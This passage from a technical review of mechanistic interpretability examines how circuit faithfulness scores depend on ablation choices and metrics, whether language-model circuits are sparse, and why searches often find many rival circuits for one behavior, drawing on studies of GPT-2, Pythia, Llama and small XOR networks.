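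Of these explanations, normalization is no evidence against independence, but a backup that switches on only after a loss directly contradicts it. Whether a standing coupling contradicts it depends on what counts as a component's role. A counterweight keeps its role if the role is the rule that turns its input into its output, because only its input has changed. But if a component's role is its contribution to the answer, the Mistral neuron gains a new role.

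A circuit diagram could allow for this by including the coupled units and the slope of each coupling. It would predict their responses at any dose within the natural range, with far less work than testing every combination of ablations. But the diagram would no longer be sparse, because one or two core neurons per model were reliably coupled to 68 of the 81 units tested, and many untested units may be coupled too. The slopes would also fail to predict some combined effects, since in models with two core neurons, small changes to both sometimes moved later units by more than the sum of the separate effects.

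## How much of a model's behavior circuits reproduce

A circuit can fall short as an explanation even if no component compensates for another. It may leave out parts that matter, or need so many parts that it explains little. Researchers check for the first problem by measuring faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behavior the circuit reproduces, and for the second by measuring the circuit's size. The indirect object identification circuit had a faithfulness of 87%. Both measurements depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

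### What a faithfulness score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested published circuits while varying the details of the test. For indirect object identification, they ablated everything outside the circuit and calculated

faithfulness = 100% × (circuit's margin) / (full model's margin)

where the margin is again the correct name's logit minus the wrong one's. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means that it favors the wrong one.

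Anyone testing how much of a model's behavior a circuit reproduces has to decide how finely to divide the model, what to ablate, what to replace it with, and at which token positions. They must also decide whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier works and found that no two had made all the same choices.

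A circuit's score depends partly on whether the test ablates nodes or edges. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them reads. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead, the scores rose substantially. With the circuit restricted to its specified token positions, the median was well over 100%. They found this concerning because that version of the test best represents the original hypothesis. A score above 100% implies that the edges left out of the circuit were, on balance, lowering the margin.

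Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Scores rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean and were higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

For another circuit, which retrieves an athlete's sport in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, whether the circuit seemed to work depended on the ablation method. With resample ablation, it produced the right sport 0% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three sports would be right a third of the time. The replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the work that proposed the circuit, because that work was meant to find where the model recalls the fact,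 not the whole circuit.

Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge in the model carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation preserves it, because the positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can omit the edge. Earlier researchers had compared the results of three automatic search methods that used resample ablation with the circuit required under zero ablation, and all three methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work with edges and compared the results of all three with the circuit required under resample ablation. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

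The ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. With mean ablation over sentences that contain other names, a circuit for indirect object identification only has to choose the right name. With zero ablation, it also needs the parts that make the model predict a name at all. A low score may mean that the circuit is missing something, or that it was tested on more than its discoverers claimed it could do.

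### How an average hides failures

Wang and colleagues averaged the margins over all prompts before dividing. Another option is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. An invented example with four prompts shows the difference:

| Prompt | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 175% |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | −25% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
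| 4 | 1 | 4 | 400% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 154% |

Dividing the average margins gives a perfect score of 100%, while averaging the percentages gives 154%. Neither score shows that the circuit prefers the wrong name on prompt 2. The circuit's margin differs from the model's by 3, 5, 1 and 3 logits. The average difference is 3 logits, which is as large as the model's average margin.

The real circuit has the same problem. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged percentages. The scores also varied greatly between prompts. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can be this extreme when the model's own margin is close to zero. For example, a circuit margin of 2 is 20,000% of a model margin of 0.01. The spread in the middle half is harder to explain this way. Miller and colleagues conclude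 that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend that researchers also report the worst cases.

### Causal scrubbing, statistical tests and worst cases

Several groups proposed stricter tests between 2022 and 2024. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether each component does what researchers claim it does, as well as whether it belongs in the circuit. Miller and colleagues explain that the researcher replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a component is supposed to detect even numbers, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should leave the output unchanged.

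Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads in the name-moving circuit pass on only the position of the repeated name. A researcher could test this by replacing the heads' output with their output on a sentence that has a different repeated name in the same position. These heads also pass on the name's identity, so the margin would fall from 3.30 to 2.31, according to the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted. The drop would show that the claim about the heads' role is wrong, although they would still belong in the circuit.

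Causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through or skip the MLP layer. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left such experiments out of their study, noting that the approach is often intractable in practice.

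Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts, with 40–60% allowed. In the localization test, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's performance is statistically independent of the original model's. In the minimality test, they add a random path to the circuit, and removing any of the circuit's own edges should matter more than removing an edge from that path.

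| Circuit | Equivalence | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits in compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

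The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only full language model in the study, failed every test. Both were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more harm than removing the same number of edges from outside it.

The equivalence test ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one with the pattern of the four invented prompts could pass. The localization test is very strict, since any remaining trace of the relevant information counts against the circuit. A failure could come from backups outside the circuit or from parts of the main mechanism that researchers missed. Passing either of these tests means only that the data revealed no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one.

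Redundancy may explain the failure on the minimality test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the circuit for later years and about 20% of those in the name-moving circuit with little loss of faithfulness. They removed these edges without first disabling the name movers, so the backup heads would probably seem to contribute little. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion avoids this problem.

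In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They tested three of the same circuits, each on a million pairs of prompts, by combining 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts that supplied the replacement activations. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs, which is 0 when both give every token the same probability and has no upper limit.

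For indirect object identification, the average divergence was 5.15, and the worst was 14.64. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 (in natural logarithms) would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 0.6%. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts. For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" even though the real prompt did not contain it.

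The circuit for later years did better, with a worst divergence of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, it agreed with the model on the most likely next token. These cases diverged because a normal prompt with a year such as 94 allows few later years, while the corrupted prompts always used 01, which allows nearly all of them.

This test is also harder than the one the circuits were designed for. In the original data for the name task, each corrupted prompt differed from its normal prompt only in the names. Here the object and the place could differ too, so some of the divergence may reflect information about objects that the circuit was never supposed to carry. Still, a failure that depends on the object being given is easy to miss in an average, especially with only eight objects in the original dataset.

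### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Because every group had tested its circuits differently, the scores were hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a common benchmark for methods that search for circuits. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as

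f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the margin between the correct answer and the answer to an altered prompt, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The fully ablated model now scores 0 and the full model still scores 1. The ablated components take their values from the altered prompt, which often has a different answer. If the model's margin is 3 on the original prompt and −3 when everything is ablated, a circuit with no preference between the answers scores (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5. A score of 50% can therefore mean that the circuit cannot do the task at all.

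Faithfulness also depends on the circuit's chosen size. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in a small Pythia model and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Including more features brought the scores closer to 1, but slowly and not steadily. Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits ranging from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, so that they don't have to pick one size, and plot faithfulness against size. Their circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

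The best methods achieved distances of 0.01 to 0.03 on indirect object identification, depending on the model, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The best distance was 0.18 on the harder science questions, which only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered well enough to include.

Even a distance of 0.03 says little about very sparse circuits, because each size counts in proportion to its share of the model. Suppose a method's circuits fail completely (f = 0) up to 2% of the edges and match the model from 5% upwards. With a straight line in between, the distance is

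0.02 × 1 + ½ × 0.03 × 1 = 0.035

Several good methods score close to this on GPT-2 small. Their results show that a modest share of the edges can reproduce the average margin, but not that 1% is enough.

The benchmark also shows how much the search method matters. One of the slowest methods ablates each edge separately and measures the exact effect. It scored 0.49 on the name task in a small Qwen model, while a fast approximation scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to use fewer examples for the slow method, and that the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing many together. Redundancy would cause such a mismatch, but it cannot fully explain the gap in scores because the fast method also scores edges one at a time.

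Results from a later competition on the same benchmark were mixed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One team noticed that the same edge could help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, so it discarded edges with inconsistent effects. This method was among the best in most cases, but on multiple-choice questions in the Llama model its distance was 0.45, while older methods had scored as low as 0.09. Another method scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in the Qwen model.

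Mueller and colleagues also provide the area under the faithfulness curve, a metric useful for finding the components that support an answer. Higher scores are better, and the best entry for the name task in GPT-2 small scored 2.43, which means that its circuits' faithfulness, averaged over sizes, was well over twice the model's. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components that oppose the correct answer, such as the negative name movers, but it then does not reproduce what the model does.

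### Attribution graphs

The circuits in these tests mostly consist of whole heads and MLP layers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a finer-grained method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method produces an attribution graph, which is a circuit for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. These features take the place of the MLP layers in a replacement model. The method also freezes the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. This makes the features' effects on one another linear, so the researchers can add them up along each path.

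The transcoder imitates the MLP layers imperfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. These nodes have no interpretation. With them, the replacement model matches the original by construction on the prompt being studied, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the behavior. How well the features explain it has to be judged by how much of the output depends on the error nodes.

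Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph also shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with frozen attention could show the name "Mary" reaching the output but not how the model ruled out "John". Freezing also prevents the self-repair that comes from normalization or from attention shifting to another token. The graph therefore describes contributions in the intact model, and researchers have to test its predictions by intervening on the original model.

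In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues avoided error nodes by using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. They still froze attention and normalization to estimate each neuron's importance, but they evaluated the resulting circuits on the original model. They repeated an Anthropic example in which the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after they had manually excluded 12. They then picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic had found in a different model.

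Strengthening or suppressing a group of neurons changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the model has parts with recognizable roles. But the hand-picked neurons are less than a tenth of those the method found, so the example provides little evidence about how much of the model's behavior these groups reproduce.

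### Sparse neurons and dense computation

Arora and colleagues measured coverage on subject-verb agreement, in which the model must follow "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They tested four sentence templates and mean-ablated every neuron outside the circuit. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness. That is a very small share of the total, since the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every position.

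They also found that circuits made of neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, although both describe the same computation. Each neuron writes a whole vector to the residual stream. A single active neuron might write (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which counts as one unit in a circuit of neurons but four in a circuit of output coordinates. In the Llama model, an output vector has 4,096 coordinates. Earlier researchers had used these coordinates as their baseline, which made neurons look like much worse units than they are.

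In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran 5,000 short fragments of Wikipedia text through 13 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. For each fragment, they kept only the edges that carried the largest vectors, set the rest to zero, and compared the next-token probabilities with those of the full model. They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap.

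Density here is the area under the curve of error against the share of edges kept, so it is close to 0 when a handful of edges is enough to bring the error to zero. In all the models, the average error fell roughly in a straight line as more edges were kept. A straight line from an error of 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them gives a density of 0.5, and most fragments had densities around the middle of the range. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 30% of the edges were typically enough to recover the most likely next token but not the rest of the distribution.

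Density also varied across inputs. Computation was denser when the models predicted rare words. More context made it sparser in three of the five models tested for this effect. Densities for the same fragments correlated across models, with an average coefficient of 0.48. Kervadec and colleagues take this as a sign that density depends on the text and not just on the model. But the correlation could partly reflect their method, which they used on every model and which may work less well on certain kinds of text.

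The studies differ in almost every choice that affects a faithfulness score:

| | Arora and colleagues | Kervadec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing between two verb forms in four sentence templates | Predicting the next token in Wikipedia text |
| Measure | Average margin between the two forms | Difference between the full probability distributions |
| Unit | One MLP neuron | One edge, which can carry the output of a whole MLP layer |
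| Replacement value | Average | Zero |
| Basis for selection | Estimated effect on the answer | Size of the vector |

The measure alone could produce much of the disagreement. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 0.4, "is" 0.2 and all other words 0.4. A circuit gives them 0.08, 0.04 and 0.88. In both cases "are" is twice as likely as "is", so the margin is the same and the circuit's faithfulness is 100%. But the total variation distance is

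½ × (0.32 + 0.16 + 0.48) = 0.48

so nearly half of the probability is in the wrong place. The circuit has reproduced one choice the model makes but not its prediction.

The other differences also make the 200-neuron circuit look sparser than Kervadec and colleagues' circuits. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the templates, so the 200 neurons do not have to supply the general grammar of the sentence. The attention heads also keep working, because only neurons are ablated. Under Kervadec and colleagues' zero ablation, the remaining edges have to supply everything. Their method also cannot detect sparsity inside an MLP layer, because it counts the layer's output at a token position as one edge, however few neurons produced it.

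Even the neuron circuit is sparse only in its nodes. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and pruned the edges between them, but had to keep about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Redundancy or poor tools

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that high density might imply redundancy, meaning that a sparse circuit is only one of many pathways that can do the task. But complete copies of a mechanism cannot explain why a circuit fails to reproduce all of a model's behavior, since each circuit in the earlier two-circuit example was perfectly faithful by itself.

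Redundancy could still make a network look dense if the selection method keeps parts of several copies instead of one whole copy. For example, two parallel pathways might each have an early edge that carries a small vector and a late edge that carries a large one. A method that keeps the two edges with the largest vectors would keep both late edges and fail to reproduce the behavior, even if the two edges of either pathway would have been enough. Kervadec and colleagues selected edges by vector size, so their results may overestimate how much of the network is needed, and they acknowledge that better methods could lower the density. Their selection still did better than a random one, both when they kept only the selected edges and when they removed only those.

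The clearest test for redundancy is to remove the circuit and measure how much of the behavior survives. When Arora and colleagues removed their roughly 200 neurons, almost none of the effect that depends on MLP neurons remained. For this narrow task, the other neurons do not seem to contain a second copy that takes over. The measurement excludes anything the attention heads can do without the neurons, since that also survives in the baseline with all MLP neurons ablated.

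When a circuit is large because of poor units or a poor search method, better ones give a smaller circuit for the same behavior in the same model. Switching from output coordinates to neurons made circuits smaller, and so did replacing an older method of estimating each neuron's importance. At least some of the apparent density in earlier work therefore came from the units and search methods. How much of the density on ordinary text would disappear in the same way is unknown, because the neuron results cover two verb forms at a time and the density results do not cover the inside of MLP layers.

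## Searches that find many circuits for one behavior

A better search may find a smaller circuit, but that does not make it the only circuit that works. Researchers who deliberately look for rivals tend to find them, sometimes in huge numbers. What the rivals mean for uniqueness depends on where they come from:

| Explanation | What it says about the network | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several mechanisms can each do the job | Removing one circuit leaves another working |
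| Unstable search | One mechanism does the job, and the search picks arbitrarily among interchangeable connections | Repeated searches disagree about many connections but agree on those that do most of the work |
| Weak standard | The network may use only one of the circuits, or none of them | A stricter test rules some of them out |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network.

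### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation provide identifiability, meaning that incompatible explanations can't all pass. A language model has too many possible circuits to list, so they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation must state which simpler logic gates the network combines and which neurons act as those gates.

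One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every subnetwork with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that always gave the right output. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron. An assignment was valid if the neuron's activations split cleanly into a group for 0 and a group for 1, consistent with the gates feeding into it. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

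The opposite strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. For example, XOR is the same as "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Suppose a researcher thinks a certain neuron stores the value of "A or B". To test this, the researcher records the neuron's activation when both inputs are 0 and copies it into a run where the inputs are 0 and 1. The output should change from 1 to 0, because the copied value makes "A or B" false. A location passes if the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 sets of locations that passed, including some for each algorithm.

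No network had exactly one interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of valid sets of locations rose from 8 to 3,700.

Some of these explanations differ only in notation. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every valid set of locations. The list includes the algorithms "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". These are logically equivalent and have their gates in the same two neurons, so they differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Other explanations on the list differ in substance, since the "A or B" gate can be in either of two neurons.

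Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate, so an unstable search cannot explain these results. Spare capacity may explain part of them, since training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The main problem, however, seems to be a weak standard for what counts as a valid explanation. Even untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate had more than one valid explanation. Keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one.

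Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, and each of these becomes a circuit for the whole network if the earlier layers stay intact. But the layers they searched were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about language models.

### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2. They started from a search method that learns a score for every edge, which determines whether the circuit keeps it. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimizes

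loss = fidelity + a × sparsity + b × completeness + c × overlap

where a, b and c are weights. The fidelity term penalizes wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalizes extra edges. The completeness term penalizes a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The overlap term is the expected share of the model's edges that the new circuit takes from the old one.

For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the model. Both always ranked the correct name above the wrong one, even with every edge outside the circuit set to zero. They shared 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not have a unique mechanism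 for such tasks. They add that the alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active in normal operation.

Removing either circuit, however, reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. If the circuits were separate mechanisms, the other one should have kept working. Either the few shared edges are essential, or other edges left in the model disrupt the remaining circuit.

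Across 20 searches for the same task, the circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. There is good evidence that these shared edges matter. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone were more than 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues nevertheless consider the overlap negligible.

Three of the 11 connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the part of head 10.7 that determines what it writes, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is strange because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally makes "Mary" less likely.

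The parts of the head that determine where it attends probably receive no input, so the head attends equally to every earlier token. It would then suppress each name in proportion to how often the name occurs, and "John" occurs twice. If so, the three edges produce the right answer by a mechanism that the intact model does not use. They pass because the test only measures which name is more likely.

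Chen and colleagues argue that even these edges are dispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. But removing any two reduced it to about 31%, and new searches that excluded all three found no circuit above 80% accuracy. Searches without the three edges succeeded only when Chen and colleagues treated sentences that begin "Mary and John" and those that begin "John and Mary" as separate tasks. This is easier because the right answer within each task is always the first name mentioned or always the second, so a circuit no longer needs to detect which name occurs twice.

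Some of the disagreement between circuits also seems to come from a weak standard for what counts as one. When Chen and colleagues trained another search method to choose the right name, the two most different circuits overlapped by only 6%. When they trained it to meet the stricter standard of matching the model's full probability distribution, the minimum overlap rose to 34%.

Some of the differences between circuits came from the search itself. ACDC, a common search algorithm, works backward from the output to the input, removing each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. The order in which it checks the heads within a layer is arbitrary, but when Chen and colleagues changed only this order, the resulting circuits shared just 174 of 608 edges.

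### The theorem that low-overlap circuits exist

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem which says that, under certain assumptions, a model has several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof relies on different groups of numbers having the same sum. Suppose six edges add 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to the margin between "Mary" and "John" on one prompt, so the full model's margin is 5.2. There are 20 possible circuits of three edges. Their margins lie between 1.9 and 3.3, which allows only 15 different values in steps of 0.1, so at least two circuits must tie. Here is one such pair, with no edge in common:

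1.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.6

1.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.6

Each circuit has half the full model's margin, but both still predict "Mary", so their accuracy is perfect. The theorem also allows logits to change without changing the prediction. If the model's top logit leads the next one by at least γ on every prompt, a circuit makes the same predictions as the model as long as each of its logits differs from the model's by less than γ/2.

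In general, let each circuit have s edges, let each edge change a logit by at most B, and count two outputs as equal if they differ by at most δ. If the researcher records D numbers in total, such as two logits for each prompt, the number of distinguishable outputs is at most about

K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D

If there are more than K circuits of this size, two of them must give nearly the same output. To guarantee that the two also have little overlap, the average number of circuits per output must exceed the number that overlap heavily with any given circuit.

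This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows, because D is an exponent. If circuits drawn from the six edges also had to tie on a second prompt with another 15 possible values, there would be 225 combinations and only 20 circuits, so a tie would not be guaranteed. The circuits in the experiments had around 1,200 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges. For circuits of this size and an overlap of at most 4.1%, the condition holds only when D is 3 or less, even if no edge can change a logit by more than δ. With two logits per prompt, the guarantee therefore covers only one prompt. The experiments show that low-overlap circuits can still exist when the condition fails, but the theorem does not explain those circuits.

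The proof's other assumptions are doubtful too. It treats the effects of edges as approximately additive and leaves out normalization. But keeping only 4% of the edges changes the model drastically, and effects on this scale are often not additive, as removing the name movers and their backups together showed. A tie also shows only that two circuits agree, and both could give the wrong answer. The theorem separately assumes that each circuit stays close to the full model, which is much of what it is meant to prove.

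### Circuits that can replace one another

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits for one task also compute different things. Their task uses a repeated phrase of the kind that induction heads continue. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and must predict the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

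The edges that ACDC found for only one band did not function specifically for that band. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81–97% as much as on the band they came from. The circuits had at first seemed specialized because two circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands (38.5% compared with 36.6% in the largest model).

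Repeated searches on one band found circuits that differed almost as much. In the largest model, the three circuits for a band shared only 21–27% of their edges. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on the words used in another search as on the words used in its own. Across the five models, the ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017.

The researchers explain this as sampling from an equivalence class, a set of different subgraphs that do the same thing. If two edges can each carry the same information, ACDC can remove whichever it checks first and then has to keep the other. A small change in the input may determine which edge it keeps. The search is unstable because the network has some redundancy between individual connections, though not between whole mechanisms. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the model had no second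 circuit that worked without it.

In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were together almost as accurate as a full circuit. The edges found in all five were much less accurate, recovering only 14% of a circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Interchangeable edges would produce this pattern, because requiring an edge to appear every time excludes any edge that has a substitute, even if the circuit needs one of the two.

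To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorized answer when given a different cue. In six of these models, direct ablations showed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still have missed specialization at particular token positions or inside a component.

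### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Goodfire, an interpretability company, demonstrated that removing 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026) responded in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* by asking how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect.

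The experiments used three smaller models and questions that take two steps to answer, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

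Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, and the more confident cases also involved different questions. But simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. A margin of 3.5 takes four neurons to overcome, and the 12 neurons can be split into three separate sets of four. A margin of 7.5 takes eight, so any two sets that large must overlap.

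These results can be explained without redundancy. If two sets of neurons were backups for each other, as in an OR gate, changing only one set would leave the answer intact. Here each set changed the answer by itself, and the neurons' effects were roughly additive. Many sets qualified because the standard was only that a set could change the answer, and more than one set can do that. Yavuz did not look for circuits that reproduce the behavior.

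Whether a group of neurons seems to matter can also depend on the intervention. In a separate experiment, a 600-million-parameter Qwen model chose between two possible capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model apparently depends on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the signal helps it distinguish between capitals.

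A search using zero ablation would probably include these neurons, and one using resample ablation would leave them out. The two circuits would not conflict, because the ablation method partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. The two methods do not always give different results. For the two-step questions in the larger Qwen model, neurons that Yavuz had selected by zero ablation had about the same effect under either method.

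### One mechanism behind several circuits

A behavior may have a single mechanism even when circuits with different edges can produce it. Wang and colleagues' diagram has three name movers that do much the same job. A circuit that used only two of them would have different edges but carry out the same steps. On this view, researchers should count mechanisms, and two circuits are competing explanations only if they carry out different steps.

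The results from Bayat Makou and colleagues fit this view best. The edges common to all conditions included a disproportionate number from heads that attend to the previous token. In the largest model, they also included edges from all 25 heads that showed the attention pattern of induction heads. These two kinds of heads carry out the two steps of the circuit first described in toy models, so the circuits share a recognizable algorithm even though they differ in many other edges.

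The reply works less well for the circuits that Chen and colleagues found. A circuit that counts names would give the same answers on the original sentences as one that finds the repeated name and copies the other, but by a different mechanism. Other inputs could distinguish the two. If the sentence mentioned "Mary" a second time, the three-edge circuit should no longer favor either name, because each would occur twice. In Wang and colleagues' version of this test, the full model usually still favored the right name.

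A higher-level description doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In the XOR networks, even a single circuit usually had many valid interpretations. To show that two circuits share a mechanism, researchers would have to intervene on the proposed steps in both and check that the outputs change in the same way, including on inputs unlike those used in the search. Even this may not be conclusive, because several algorithms passed such an intervention test in the XOR network on every possible input.

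## Whether circuits can be reused, combined or trained in

A circuit is more plausibly a real part of a network if it does the same job in more than one task, and if researchers can predict what it will do when they combine it with another circuit. Some of the best evidence for circuits comes from tasks that share a step, and from networks trained to have separable parts.

### One mechanism in two tasks

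*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares indirect object identification with a task called Colored Objects, in which each prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. The wording has little in common with the sentences about Mary and John, but in both tasks the model must choose one item from a list and copy it.

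In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for both tasks begin with duplicate token heads and induction heads, which here detect the second "pencil", and end with mover heads. In the middle step, Colored Objects relies on a few "content gatherer" heads instead of the S-inhibition heads. These pass information to the mover heads about which object the question refers to. The researchers took the most important 2% of heads at each stage and found 32 heads across the two circuits, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both.

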